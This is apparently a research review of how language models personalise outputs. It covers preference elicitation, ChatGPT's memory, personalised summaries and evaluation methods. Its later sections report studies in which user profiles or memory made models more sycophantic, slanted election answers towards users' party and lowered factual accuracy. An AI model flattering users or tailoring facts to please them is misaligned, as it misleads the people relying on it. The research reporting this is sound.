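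The researchers analysed failures in a separate task, where the assistant had to answer a question such as which restaurants to visit in Mumbai. In that example, the simulated user avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini began with general questions and asked about dietary restrictions in its third. Qwen asked about regions of India, then about dishes and festivals, and reached dietary restrictions in its fifth question. Assistants sometimes missed a preference altogether, but more often they discovered it and then neglected or contradicted it later in the conversation, or applied it only partly in the final answer. A model may therefore fail to act on a preference even when it is in the context.

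Questions work much better when the assistant has been told what kind of thing it is looking for. In games of 20 Questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku identified a hidden fruit 90% of the time when told the object was a fruit, and 7% of the time otherwise. For summaries, developers could give the assistant a short list of topics to ask about, such as the reader's purpose and prior knowledge.

The summarisation figures are probably too high. Tsaknakis and colleagues had other models check the judge's work on the restaurant-style questions, and these found that it had followed its instructions in only 74% of conversations. Such errors add up in the summarisation test, because the assistant gets up to ten attempts and passes as soon as the judge accepts one. If a judge wrongly accepted 5% of unsuitable summaries, an assistant that never produced a suitable one would still pass 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

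Interviews with real people have produced more modest results. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred a feed built from an interview about their wishes 48% of the time, preferred a baseline feed 29% of the time, and had no preference in the rest. Interviewing people worked somewhat better than having them specify a feed by hand, which suggests that the questions helped them express something they would otherwise have left out.

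### What ChatGPT remembers

ChatGPT was the first major assistant to have memory, and Gemini and Claude now have it too. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's documentation, which describes two ways to create a memory. Users can ask ChatGPT to remember something, or ChatGPT can, without being asked, save details that might be useful later. It saves memories with an internal tool called "bio", which stores a short note for future conversations. Users can review, change and delete these notes.

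According to the documentation, preferences, recurring tasks and anything the user asks ChatGPT to remember are suitable for memory. ChatGPT should not save trivial or short-lived facts, and it should save sensitive information, such as a person's religion or health, only if the user explicitly asks.

Dash and colleagues compared these rules with what ChatGPT had stored. The European data protection law (GDPR) lets people obtain a copy of the data a company holds about them. Eighty regular users obtained their ChatGPT histories this way and donated them. Of these histories, 65 contained memory entries, 2,050 in total.

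Only 84 entries (4%) followed a message with a phrase such as "remember" or "add to memory", so ChatGPT created 96% of them unprompted. The exact number depends on how researchers recognise a request. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of health information in ChatGPT's memory, also accepts approximate matches to allow for misspellings and mixed languages. When its matching was too loose, questions like "do you remember the news?" counted as commands. Even if Dash and colleagues missed as many requests as they found, 92% of the entries would still be automatic. Users may have been glad to have some of these, but the study didn't ask them.

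Most entries were faithful to what the user had said. On average, 84% of the words in an entry also appeared in the user's history, which included earlier memories. Because shared words don't guarantee the same meaning, GPT-4o also rated how well the history supported each entry. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased and 14% as logical inferences, leaving 9% with weak or no support. One user who asked for "bands like Nirvana" got the entry "User likes Nirvana", which is a reasonable guess, but the request could have been for a friend's party.

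About 28% of the entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% contained data in its specially protected categories, most often health data. ChatGPT had stored health information about 35% of the participants, despite OpenAI's rule. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o labelled the entries, and its labels matched those of human annotators on only 74% of a sample.

Psychological information appeared in 52% of the entries, including some of those above. Nearly three quarters of the psychological entries recorded desires, a category that includes preferences and goals, while 14% recorded emotions. ChatGPT thus mostly saved things that are likely to last, as the documentation says it should. However, Dash and colleagues warn that answers adapted to users' lasting beliefs may trap them in a filter bubble.

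For summarisation, the most useful entries would be about what the reader already knows, the k in Peyrard's formula. One entry recorded that a user had learned that a Gantt chart is a tool for managing projects. But only 7% of the psychological entries, or about 4% of all entries, concerned knowledge. Such notes also go out of date quickly, because every summary adds to what the reader knows.

### Preferences that people can't state

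Asking users is usually enough to learn things they know about themselves, such as why they need a summary and what they have already read. Users can also express wishes that contradict their behaviour. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) describes a recommender that accepts requests like "I want content that helps me learn about other perspectives" and balances them against signals such as clicks. Someone who asks for this may have clicked mostly on articles they agreed with, so a recommender that relied on their history would suggest the wrong articles.

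Length may also be easier to ask about than to infer, since a direct question would take only a few seconds. Chen and colleagues found lasting differences in how much people reward length. On their scale, the average weight was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter responses when all else is equal. But with a median of only six conversations per person, the ratings couldn't reliably show who those people were. When the researchers estimated people's weights for various features from two halves of their conversations, the two estimates had an average correlation of just 0.02.

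Trade-offs, such as that between brevity and completeness in a summary, are harder to put into words. Readers may not know how much longer they would let a summary be to include the Warren Commission until they see one version that mentions it and one that doesn't.

Some judgements may be impossible to put into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, using 317 million real judgements, including votes on short stories and decisions to accept academic papers. They had language models search for criteria to explain each set of judgements, then compared predictions from the best criteria with those of a model trained directly on the texts and judgements. They also estimated how much undiscovered criteria could add. Written criteria could capture at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics,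 law and journalism, but less in fiction and peer review. The criteria tended to fall further short for work that was novel, surprising or clearly written.

These figures are for preferences that many people share. The study doesn't separate individual taste from random error, so it can't show how much of one person's taste can be described. But if an extensive automated search can't describe everything readers like about a story, a few lines in a settings page are unlikely to do so. Models that relied more on the stated criteria also lost some of the preference that the criteria didn't cover. An instruction such as "use short sentences" could similarly lead an assistant to neglect qualities that the user likes but didn't mention.

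People's choices can in principle reveal preferences they can't describe, but a few choices rarely do, as the small gains on PRISM show. The profiles that captured Glasp users' lasting tastes drew on six months of highlighting.

A system can also use words to interpret choices. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), people choose between two responses, and the system states in plain language what it would infer from each choice. They can confirm or edit each statement, and the system fits its model to the choices while keeping the weights close to what the statements imply. Suppose a reader picks the Kennedy summary with more politics, and the system infers that they prefer politics to basic facts. The reader could correct this to "I already know the basic facts about Kennedy". Either explanation fits the choice, but the correction would stop the system from leaving out the basic facts on subjects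 the reader has never studied.

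## How much does knowing the user improve the output?

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Zervas, 2026) estimates how much knowing a user's preferences helps a service choose between responses from several language models. The baseline always used the model with the highest average value to users. The paper compares this baseline with routers, which are programs that pick which model's response to show. A router that considered only the prompt was predicted to win 54% of comparisons with the baseline, and one that also considered the user's preferences was predicted to win 65%.

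Since 50% would mean no improvement, adapting to the prompt added 4 points and adapting to the user added another 11. The 4 points understate the value of adapting to the topic, because the baseline model also receives the prompt and already answers a question about Kennedy's childhood differently from one about his assassination. They measure only what a service gains by sending different prompts to different models. The baseline has no information about the user's preferences, so there is much more room to improve on it by adapting to the user.

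Zervas found that steering the baseline model, by stating the user's preferences in its prompt, worked about as well as the personalised router, and that combining the two worked even better. A shared model therefore seems to be limited mainly by missing information, which the prompt can supply if someone knows the user's preferences. Steering also takes less compute. The routers chose among finished responses, so a service using one would have to generate several and discard all but one. Choosing the model beforehand worked less well, because the router then has to predict what each model will generate.

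### What a predicted win rate can show

These percentages are predictions rather than counts of people's choices, because Zervas evaluated the routers using estimates of users' preferences. This method can test many routing rules without asking people to compare new responses each time, but any mistakes in the estimates carry over into the results.

Errors in estimating users' preferences can make personalisation look better than it is. Suppose a user likes two responses equally, but the estimates wrongly put one of them ahead by 0.62. A router using these estimates picks that response. The Bradley-Terry formula gives it a predicted win rate of 65%, although the true rate is 50%. To rule this out, researchers have to check the predictions against choices not used to make the estimates, or show the selected responses to the users.

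Even an accurate win rate doesn't show how much better the winning response is. It is also an average, which can hide large differences between users. A rate of 65% could mean that every user prefers the personalised response 65% of the time, or that half of them prefer it 80% of the time and the other half only 50%, which is no better than chance.

*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) provides more evidence that users differ. It ranks language models separately for each user and compares these rankings with the overall one. With one ranking method, the average correlation was only 0.04, and it was near zero or negative for 57% of users. With Elo ratings, a chess system in which the gap between two ratings predicts who will win, the correlation was 0.43. Neither figure reliably measures how much people disagree, because the result depends so much on the method. If each person has compared only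 a few models, random error will also lower the correlation, even among people with the same tastes.

The users also asked about different topics and wrote in different styles, and both influenced which models they preferred. A programmer and a novelist may rank two models differently because one model writes better code and the other writes better prose. A person's ranking therefore reflects what they ask about as well as what they like. A router can handle the dependence on topic by reading the prompt.

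### Do summaries differ as much as readers do?

Researchers have tried to measure personalisation in summaries directly. EGISES and PerSEval, mentioned earlier, compare how much a system's summaries differ between readers with how much those readers' ideal summaries differ.

Suppose a newcomer and a specialist each write an ideal summary of the same articles about Kennedy. On a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means completely different, their summaries differ by 0.6. The system also writes a summary for each of them, and these two differ by some amount as well. In simplified form, EGISES depends on the ratio

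responsiveness = smaller difference / larger difference

The table shows what this ratio would be for four systems.

| System | Difference between its two summaries | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Gives both readers the same summary | 0 | 0 |
| Adapts partly to each reader | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Gives each reader their own ideal summary | 0.6 | 1 |
| Gives each reader the other's ideal summary | 0.6 | 1 |

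The last system gets a perfect score even though it has mixed up the two readers. PerSEval therefore adds a penalty when summaries are far from what their readers wanted.

Models without personalisation have often beaten personalised ones, although by this logic a system that gives everyone the same summary should do badly. One possible reason is that a language model usually writes a slightly different summary each time, even from the same input. If two of its summaries differ by 0.3, it gets a responsiveness of 0.5 without any information about the readers. Another is that a general model may receive a clue about the reader in its input, such as a headline they liked, and a strong one can use it better than a weak system designed for personalisation. In that case, the result supports steering a shared model rather than ignoring the user.

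The ideal summaries are another source of error, because people with the same preferences can write different summaries of the same text. Suppose two newcomers want the same things, but their ideal summaries happen to differ by 0.4. A system that gives both the same excellent summary gets a responsiveness of 0. To score well, it would have to reproduce differences that neither reader cares about.

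### Summaries that match an author

ComPSum, the system presented in *Comparative Personalization for Multi-document Summarization* (Li and Chaturvedi, 2025), learns about a person from texts that person has written, without using ideal summaries. It pairs each text with one by someone else on the same subject, such as another review of the same book, which reduces the risk of confusing the topic with the person's taste. A language model describes how the person's style and choice of content differ from the other writers', then uses the description and the person's texts to write a summary of up to 100 words.

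To evaluate the summaries, the researchers built a test called AuthorMap. A system summarises the same documents for two people. A language model then sees both summaries, along with texts by one of the people, and has to decide which summary belongs with those texts. This should be possible if the summaries reflect each person's habits. Because both summaries cover the same documents, the model can't rely on a difference in topic. The test would also detect a system that mixed up its readers, which EGISES would miss.

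Li and Chaturvedi first checked AuthorMap on texts that the two people had actually written about the same event or book, and it matched them correctly in most cases.

| Basis for the match | News articles | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 76.7% | 89.0% |
| Choice of content | 71.6% | 82.7% |

The language model fails on content in more than a quarter of news cases even when the texts are genuine, so a system that imitated people perfectly wouldn't score 100%. Still, AuthorMap can compare systems over thousands of cases. Li and Chaturvedi found that ComPSum consistently did better than earlier methods with several language models, while keeping its summaries relevant and factual.

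This is good evidence that summaries can reflect differences between people and not just between topics. But the people in the test are journalists and Amazon reviewers, and the system learns from what they write. A journalist who always writes about the political side of a story may want a summary to cover the other sides, because they have already researched the politics. Someone who writes chatty reviews may prefer a concise summary. None of these authors read the summaries, so the study can't show that they would have liked them.

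### Readers who judge for themselves

The human study in *Information Satisfaction* offers much more relevant evidence. Its 20 participants included researchers, nurses and students. Each described their expertise, research area and reason for using the system, then asked up to eight questions from their own work. For each question, the system found ten abstracts of academic papers, and two language models each summarised them twice, once with the participant's description and once without it. The participants then compared the four summaries in a knockout tournament, without being told which was which.

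Participants preferred the personalised summary in 58.5% of the 248 comparisons between a personalised and a non-personalised one. In some of these comparisons, the two summaries also came from different models, which makes the result harder to interpret. In the first round, when both summaries came from the same model, participants preferred the personalised one in 51 of 89 comparisons (57.3%), which could easily be chance.

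A statistical analysis that accounted for the difference between the models gave a stronger result for the better model, DeepSeek-V3.1. It estimated that participants would prefer that model's personalised summary to its general one 65% of the time (odds of 1.86 to 1). The uncertainty range runs from 50% to 77%, so the benefit could be large or almost nothing. Personalised summaries won 63.2% of finals in the study, but that figure includes finals between two personalised summaries, which a personalised summary was certain to win.

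The choice of model mattered more than the description of the reader. DeepSeek-V3.1 beat Llama-3.3-70B in 73% of direct first-round comparisons. When Llama's output competed with a general one, participants were also more likely to prefer the general one if it came from DeepSeek. As in the early research on web search, someone with a poor system may gain more from a better shared system than from a personalised version of their own.

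The general summaries also answered the participant's question, so these comparisons measure only what the description adds. The gain would probably be larger for a request as vague as "summarise this". However, no participant saw a summary based on someone else's description, so the experiment can't show how much the benefit depends on describing the individual. If one nurse's description had worked just as well for another nurse, the system would need to know only the reader's job and purpose.

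The study's automatic measures did no better when they included the reader's description. One split a summary into claims and used a language model to judge what share of them was relevant to the reader. Another listed what the reader would need to know and checked how much of it the summary covered.

They probably fail partly because they rely on a language model to predict what the reader needs. They also give each piece of information equal weight and ignore what the reader already knows, which is k in Peyrard's formula. A summary written for a specialist could therefore score highly for including five relevant facts the specialist already knows.

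### Reward models that don't see the user

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) runs a similar test on reward models. It uses questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each with a list of what the person asking wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that followed the list and another that deliberately avoided it. A reward model passes if it prefers the first answer. This table shows how often some of the models passed.

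| Model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |
| VPL | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| Fine-tuned Bradley-Terry model | 59.3% | 57.5% | 60.9% |

No model passed 76% in any domain. Ma and colleagues present this as a failure to personalise, but by default the general models received only the question and the two answers, with no information about the person. The general models did surprisingly well, given that none could reliably do better than 50% if the answers differed only in whether they suited that person.

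One explanation is that most people would share many of the listed wishes. Ma and colleagues accept some overlap. The two kinds of answer also differed in general quality, though the researchers tried to keep it equal. For questions about society, human annotators rated the matching answers 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness on average, and the others 4.30. A model can therefore pass many of the tests by choosing the answer that would be more helpful to anyone.

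Gemini-3-Flash may have had another advantage, since it wrote all the answers it was judging. VPL was also at a disadvantage, because it normally learns from several choices by the same person and the dataset has only one question per person. An adapted version of VPL still beat an ordinary Bradley-Terry model based on the same language model in two of the three domains.

Ma and colleagues found that standard reward models became less accurate when their input included the raw record of a user's past questions. These models had been trained to score a question and an answer, and their training data contained nothing like the extra text. Information about the user helps only if the model can use it, which may explain why steering works better in models trained to follow instructions.

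Reward models that scored well on the benchmark also tended to be better at selecting responses or training models to write them, which suggests that the benchmark measures something useful. However, the researchers judged those responses by the same kind of list they had used to build the benchmark. The result shows that the reward models can help produce answers that match a list, but not that the people who asked the questions would be happier with them.

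### Why outside raters are a poor test

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) used real chat histories but asked people other than the users to judge the results. Five language models wrote responses using facts about a user that annotators had marked as relevant. Three annotators then compared each response with a general one from the same model, on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the general response) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalised one).

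In 54.6% of cases, the personalised response was no better than the general one. Even the best models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged only slightly above 3, the neutral point. Personalisation made some of the other models' responses worse. The task was easier than it would be in practice, because people had already chosen the relevant facts for the models.

The three annotators' ratings had an average correlation of 0.325 with each other, and this disagreement limits how well any judge can predict them. If the annotators were equally reliable, a fourth person like them would have a correlation of about 0.44 with the average of the three. The reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained to predict the ratings reached only about 0.3, and the best language model used as a judge reached about 0.37. The automatic judges therefore did somewhat worse than another annotator would have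 done.

A more serious problem is that none of these people was the user. A specialist might want a summary of the Kennedy articles that leaves out the shooting and concentrates on the commission that investigated it. Three newcomers would probably agree that such a summary deserved a low rating. A reward model could learn to predict their ratings almost perfectly, but the ratings would still be wrong for the specialist.

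Telling the raters about the specialist would help, but they would then have to guess what a specialist wants, so their ratings would partly reflect their own tastes and partly their idea of specialists in general. For this reason, *Information Satisfaction* doesn't use agreement between raters as a sign of quality. Two readers with different backgrounds should disagree about the same summary, and if they always agreed, there would be little to personalise.

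Outside raters can still detect some faults, such as a factual error or a needless mention of the user's hobby. Zhang and colleagues found that people judged only about 20% of the candidate facts to be relevant to a given request, while language models selected 40% to 60%. The models agreed with each other more than the people did, so asking several models would not have revealed the problem.

Several of the openly available models, when used as judges, also gave higher ratings to responses that explicitly mentioned facts about the user. A response can do this without being adapted to the user, for example by beginning "Given your interest in machine learning" and then continuing exactly as it would have for anyone else. Such mentions made almost no difference to the human annotators' ratings, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered its ratings by 0.39 points. Across the five models, those that mentioned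 the user's details more often in their own responses also tended to rate other responses higher for doing so. A developer who trains a model with a judge that favours these mentions may teach it to talk about the user instead of adapting to them.

### What simulated users leave out

Researchers who simulate users know what each user wants because they decide it in advance. They write a profile, have a language model act according to it, and check whether the system's output fits. *PersonaFeedback* (2025) simplifies the task by giving the system the profile directly, which tests whether it can use information about a person without also testing whether it can discover that information. Among openly available models, larger ones did better, although real users don't come with the complete and accurate profiles these models were given.

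To compare real and artificial conversations, Zhang and colleagues had a language model extract lasting facts about users from both. Human annotators found problems with an additional 22% of the facts from real conversations. Most of the doubtful facts were overgeneralisations, such as inferring from a single translation request that someone was learning French. Others mistook details of a task for facts about the user. When a user asked for a fictional cover letter, the model recorded the applicant's five years of marketing experience as the user's own.

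Such mistakes are less likely in artificial conversations, where a simulated user usually reveals its profile in what it says. Real people ask questions on behalf of friends, write fiction and change jobs. They may also find it intrusive when a chatbot brings up something they mentioned months ago, a reaction that a simulated user has only if a researcher thought to include it.

Some of the errors are easy to correct. In a small test with 250 extracted facts, Zhang and colleagues used a classifier trained on human judgements to find unsupported claims, then asked the original model to revise or remove them. The share of facts that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%. Systems that save memories automatically could run a similar check before adding them to later conversations.

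Simulated preferences are also simpler than real ones. If researchers create two types of user who want opposite things, a system only has to identify each user's type. This may partly explain why VPL's large gain with simulated users disappeared on real people's choices in PRISM.

Simulated tests can also lead developers to choose the wrong design. In *LLMRouter* (2026), a router that used information about the user came first with both a simulated judge and real human preferences, but the winning version was different in each test. A developer who relied on the simulated judge would correctly conclude that personalisation helps, but might choose a version that real users like less.

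### Who benefits, and by how much

How much knowing the user helps depends on what people compare the personalised output with. *UPSHIFT* (2026) turns a user's feedback into a direction in the model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it writes, and pushes the model along that direction. For five users, an experiment compared the effect of their own directions with the effect of directions from five strangers.

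The user's own direction did better on average than a stranger's in every setup. The advantage was 32 to 72 Elo points with the smaller of two models and 37 to 105 with the larger. In the usual Elo formula, that means winning about 55% to 65% of the time. The improvement over a general response could be smaller, because a stranger's preferences might make responses worse than having no preferences at all. The experiment also had only five users, which is too few to show how many people would benefit.

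Still, this comparison suggests that part of the benefit is specific to the person. The studies of APRIL and SumRecom included no comparison of this kind.

Knowing the user helps most when their request leaves out something important. *UXBench Pro* (2026) tested responses based on user profiles in conversations across 16 subject areas. The profiles worked best for current affairs, travel and everyday services, and worst for law, shopping and computing. They also became less useful as the conversation revealed more about what the user wanted. For example, a specialist who has already asked three detailed questions about the Warren Commission gains little from a profile that lists an interest in political history.

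The apparent benefit in *UXBench Pro* also depended on whether the evaluator knew the user. An evaluator who doesn't know the user can't tell whether a response suits that person or is merely unusual. Studies with outside raters may therefore miss real improvements, and studies with simulated users may find improvements that real people wouldn't notice.

Knowing relevant facts about a user most plausibly lets a capable model win about 55% to 65% of comparisons with a general response. The upper end depends on Zervas's predictions and on the uncertain result for DeepSeek-V3.1. The best evidence for summaries comes from only 20 people, who were asking about academic research in their own fields, so most of them probably had specialised needs. A short description of their work and purpose seems to have helped them.

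There is much less evidence that learning finer differences in taste can improve summaries. On PRISM, personal reward models did little or no better than a shared one, and using Glasp readers' own histories made sentence selection worse. Although a nurse and a researcher may well need different summaries of the same paper, it is far from clear that two nurses with the same question do.

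## What does adapting to each user cost, and what should stay the same for all?

Adapting to the user seems to bring a modest improvement, but it has drawbacks. It requires personal data, including the sensitive details that Dash and colleagues found in ChatGPT's memory. It can also affect what people learn, because a system that selects facts for a reader leaves out others the reader may never hear about.

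### Election answers with memory on and off

In the last days before the November 2026 US midterms, researchers at Princeton University tested whether ChatGPT's memory affects what it tells people about politics. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), they recruited 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races: Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine. Participants told the researchers about their politics. The researchers didn't share this with ChatGPT, though it may have inferred some of it from earlier conversations.

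A browser extension sent each question through the participant's account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for. Two language models from different companies rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), without being told which answers had used memory.

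With memory on, answers moved towards the participant's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or slightly less than a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. If the ratings follow a bell curve, an answer with memory would lean further towards the participant's party than one without it about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if memory had no effect. The researchers warn that these preliminary numbers may change.

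ChatGPT almost never gives the same answer twice, so the researchers also measured how much the slant varied when the memory setting stayed the same. Two answers from different settings differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers from the same setting. The researchers describe this as "more partisan slant", but it shows only that memory changes the slant, and that change can also make an answer more balanced. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug costs got voting advice rated −1.5 with memory off and 0 with it on. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off and one rated −3 with it on, which recommended the Democratic candidate.

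Only 2 of 576 answers about voting made such open recommendations. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources, so they think the slant comes from what the answers emphasise. Tameez (2026), in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, a short notice of the audit, reports that answers with memory were also 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

Choosing what to emphasise in a summary means judging what is important. A specialist on the Kennedy assassination benefits when a summary skips the shooting and covers the politics. In the same way, a system might learn that someone cares about factory jobs and describe how tariffs affect jobs but not prices. Every sentence could be true and the reader might prefer the answer, yet people with different politics would learn different things about the same policy.

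The shift may be larger than average for people whose politics ChatGPT can infer. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks. Two models then explained one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, with and without the student's chat history. The history brought the explanations closer to the student's views only when the model could infer those views accurately. In those cases, students rated the match with their views about 0.25 to 0.5 points higher on a four-point scale.

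Models also change their answers when users state their politics. In 2023, Lazovich told ChatGPT-3.5 a user's political affiliation before asking factual questions about public figures, and left-leaning users tended to get more positive statements about left-leaning figures. Fortune (2025) describes a study of the 2024 election in which statements such as "I am a Democrat" also influenced models' answers, to varying degrees.

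### Medical summaries for people without medical training

Some of the best evidence that personalisation can help people understand a text also shows the drawbacks of personalisation. In *RELAY*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 50 people with no medical background on six Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence from many medical studies. For three reviews, participants read the plain-language summary that experts had published. For the other three, they asked a chatbot at least three questions about each review's abstract, and the system then wrote them a new summary based on the conversation.

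The average comprehension score rose from 9.03 with the experts' summaries to 9.83 with the personalised ones. Of the 50 participants, 27 did better with personalised summaries and 13 did worse, mostly by a single point, though five of them dropped by more. In some of these five cases, the conversation had introduced speculation or drawn attention away from the main findings.

Participants also rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine qualities in the survey, especially how well they explained unfamiliar ideas. But these ratings barely correlated with comprehension. A system that learns from readers' ratings could therefore produce summaries that people like more without understanding the research any better.

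The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from personalisation. Asking questions may have helped people understand, and the two kinds of summary also differed in length and style. Everyone read the experts' summaries first, so practice may also have helped. A fairer comparison would give some people a general summary by the same model after the same kind of conversation.

Chan and colleagues looked for costs in a separate test, in which five models wrote summaries with and without information about the reader. This information was either a list of facts or the same facts written as a first-person story. This table shows the results for GPT-5.2.

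| Information about the reader | Requested help provided | Claims supported by the abstract | Added explanations confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 97.6% | 64.2% |
| List of facts | 55.4% | 95.2% | 50.9% |
| First-person story | 52.5% | 92.3% | 48.8% |

Personalised summaries gave readers much more of the help they had asked for, such as explanations of particular terms. However, the abstract supported fewer of their claims, and far fewer of the added explanations passed a check against the medical literature. Both measures fell for all five models. The check used only five excerpts per claim, so an unconfirmed explanation isn't necessarily wrong, but readers without medical training would find it hard to notice an error.

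The first-person story also led some models to introduce or strengthen biased descriptions of protected groups. Qwen3-4B did so most often, in 6.5% of its summaries, while GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 did so in none.

### Does knowing the user make a model more agreeable?

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't. Jain and colleagues tested models for it using ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit, where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a response as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. They tested the models with no information about the user, with two weeks of the user's conversations, and with a memory profile distilled from those conversations.

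| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. The instruction to personalise the response, which accompanied the profile, may have mattered more than the facts in the profile. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, didn't change significantly in either condition, so the problem isn't inevitable.

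*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with invented users, found a smaller average effect. It tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement, and counted agreement as a failure only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. Placing a matching user profile directly before the message raised the failure rate by 7.0 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user had little effect, so the extra text alone didn't cause the increase.

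*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) reports a more mixed pattern across nine models. When the models had a user profile, their responses were more sympathetic and hedged more, but didn't always agree more with the user. When people asked for personal advice, a judge found the personalised response more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. In debates, the personalised response was more open to the user's opinion 70% of the time. On factual questions, profiles didn't systematically make models more likely to abandon answers that users challenged.

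Much of the difference between these studies may come from the profiles they used. Kelley and Riedl assigned profiles at random, so the details were usually irrelevant to the question. Jain used profiles that described the real users, and Bhattacharjee used messages written to suit the profiles. The studies suggest that a profile is most likely to cause excessive agreement when it indicates what the user wants to hear.

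Past conversations can also distort factual answers. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had small language models play learners and ask larger models, acting as teachers, about facts the learners didn't know. When the teacher could draw on the learner's chat history, the learner's final answers were 10.5% less accurate on average. The teachers were fairly weak by current standards, and real learners might notice some of the errors or check the answers elsewhere.

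### What people choose and what serves them

Treating a user's choices as the goal is a problem when users prefer flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments with 1,604 people, including conversations about real conflicts in their lives. Participants rated flattering responses as better, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again, so a reward model trained on their choices would learn to flatter them. But as Kelley and Riedl recount, flattery also made people see their own behaviour as more justified and left them less willing to repair the relationship.

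People's immediate preferences can also conflict with their long-term goals. Someone who wants to avoid injury may still prefer extreme workouts. Kelley and Riedl simulated ten-round arguments about such cases and found that the model increasingly sided with the immediate preference as the user kept arguing. It did so more often when the user appealed to personal experience. Similarly, a student may always pick the shortest summary before an exam, even though it may not prepare them well.

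Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets of human choices and found only a weak overall preference for agreeable responses, often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Results for mistaken moral claims differed between datasets. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on responses to their own questions, they chose the more agreeable response 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries to study differences in values, they chose the more agreeable response 2 points less often.

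Giving everyone the same model doesn't remove the problem, because somebody still has to decide what that model should do. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) call the usual arrangement the "tyranny of the crowdworker", since typically fewer than 100 people supply the feedback, following guidelines from a small number of developers. One resulting system described mainly Western weddings when asked what a wedding looks like. A shared answer may not be politically neutral either. In the Ohio example, the judges thought the version without memory favoured the Democrats.

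A shared model can also flatter everyone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then chose 20 values likely to cause this problem and trained a small model on each set of instructions. On average, these models agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than models trained to do the opposite.

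However, faults are easier to find in a shared model than in a personalised one, because anyone can ask the shared model the same questions and publish the answers. To study personalised answers, the Princeton researchers had to recruit 160 people willing to run questions through their own accounts. A user who sees only one version of an answer cannot tell what the model's memory changed.

### Proposals for dividing the objective

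Kirk and colleagues compare a shared model to an off-the-shelf suit, which may fit well, especially if you have an average build, and a personalised model to a tailored suit. Personalisation could help people find information faster, read it at a suitable level, and use a dialect that the default model handles badly. It could also keep minorities' preferences from being outvoted. But it could make users too dependent on the model, reinforce their biases and divide society. The benefits and risks are hard to separate, because people may rely too much on an assistant that is more useful to them.

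One proposal has three levels of control. The law forbids some outputs, such as incitement to genocide, whatever the user wants. Within the law, each company sets its own limits, for example on extreme political content. Users then control what remains, including reading level and style.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, also combines fixed rules with defaults that users and developers can change. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, models may adjust their style but must not steer users by selectively emphasising or omitting key perspectives. If the Princeton results hold up, ChatGPT doesn't fully meet this standard.

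Two other proposals come from the research on sycophancy and factual errors. Kelley and Riedl would ideally let models adapt their tone but not their beliefs. Sun and colleagues separate questions whose answers depend on the user from those whose answers should be the same for everyone. The table shows how the four proposals apply to the choice of facts in a summary.

| Proposal | Personal | Shared | Choice of facts in a summary |
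|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Style, reading level, other permitted preferences | Legal and company limits | Personal unless a limit forbids it |
| OpenAI | Style and other defaults | Fixed rules, balance between viewpoints | Personal if it doesn't steer the reader |
| Kelley and Riedl | Tone and warmth | Accuracy and independence | Unclear |
| Sun and colleagues | Answers about the user | Answers about facts | Partly both |

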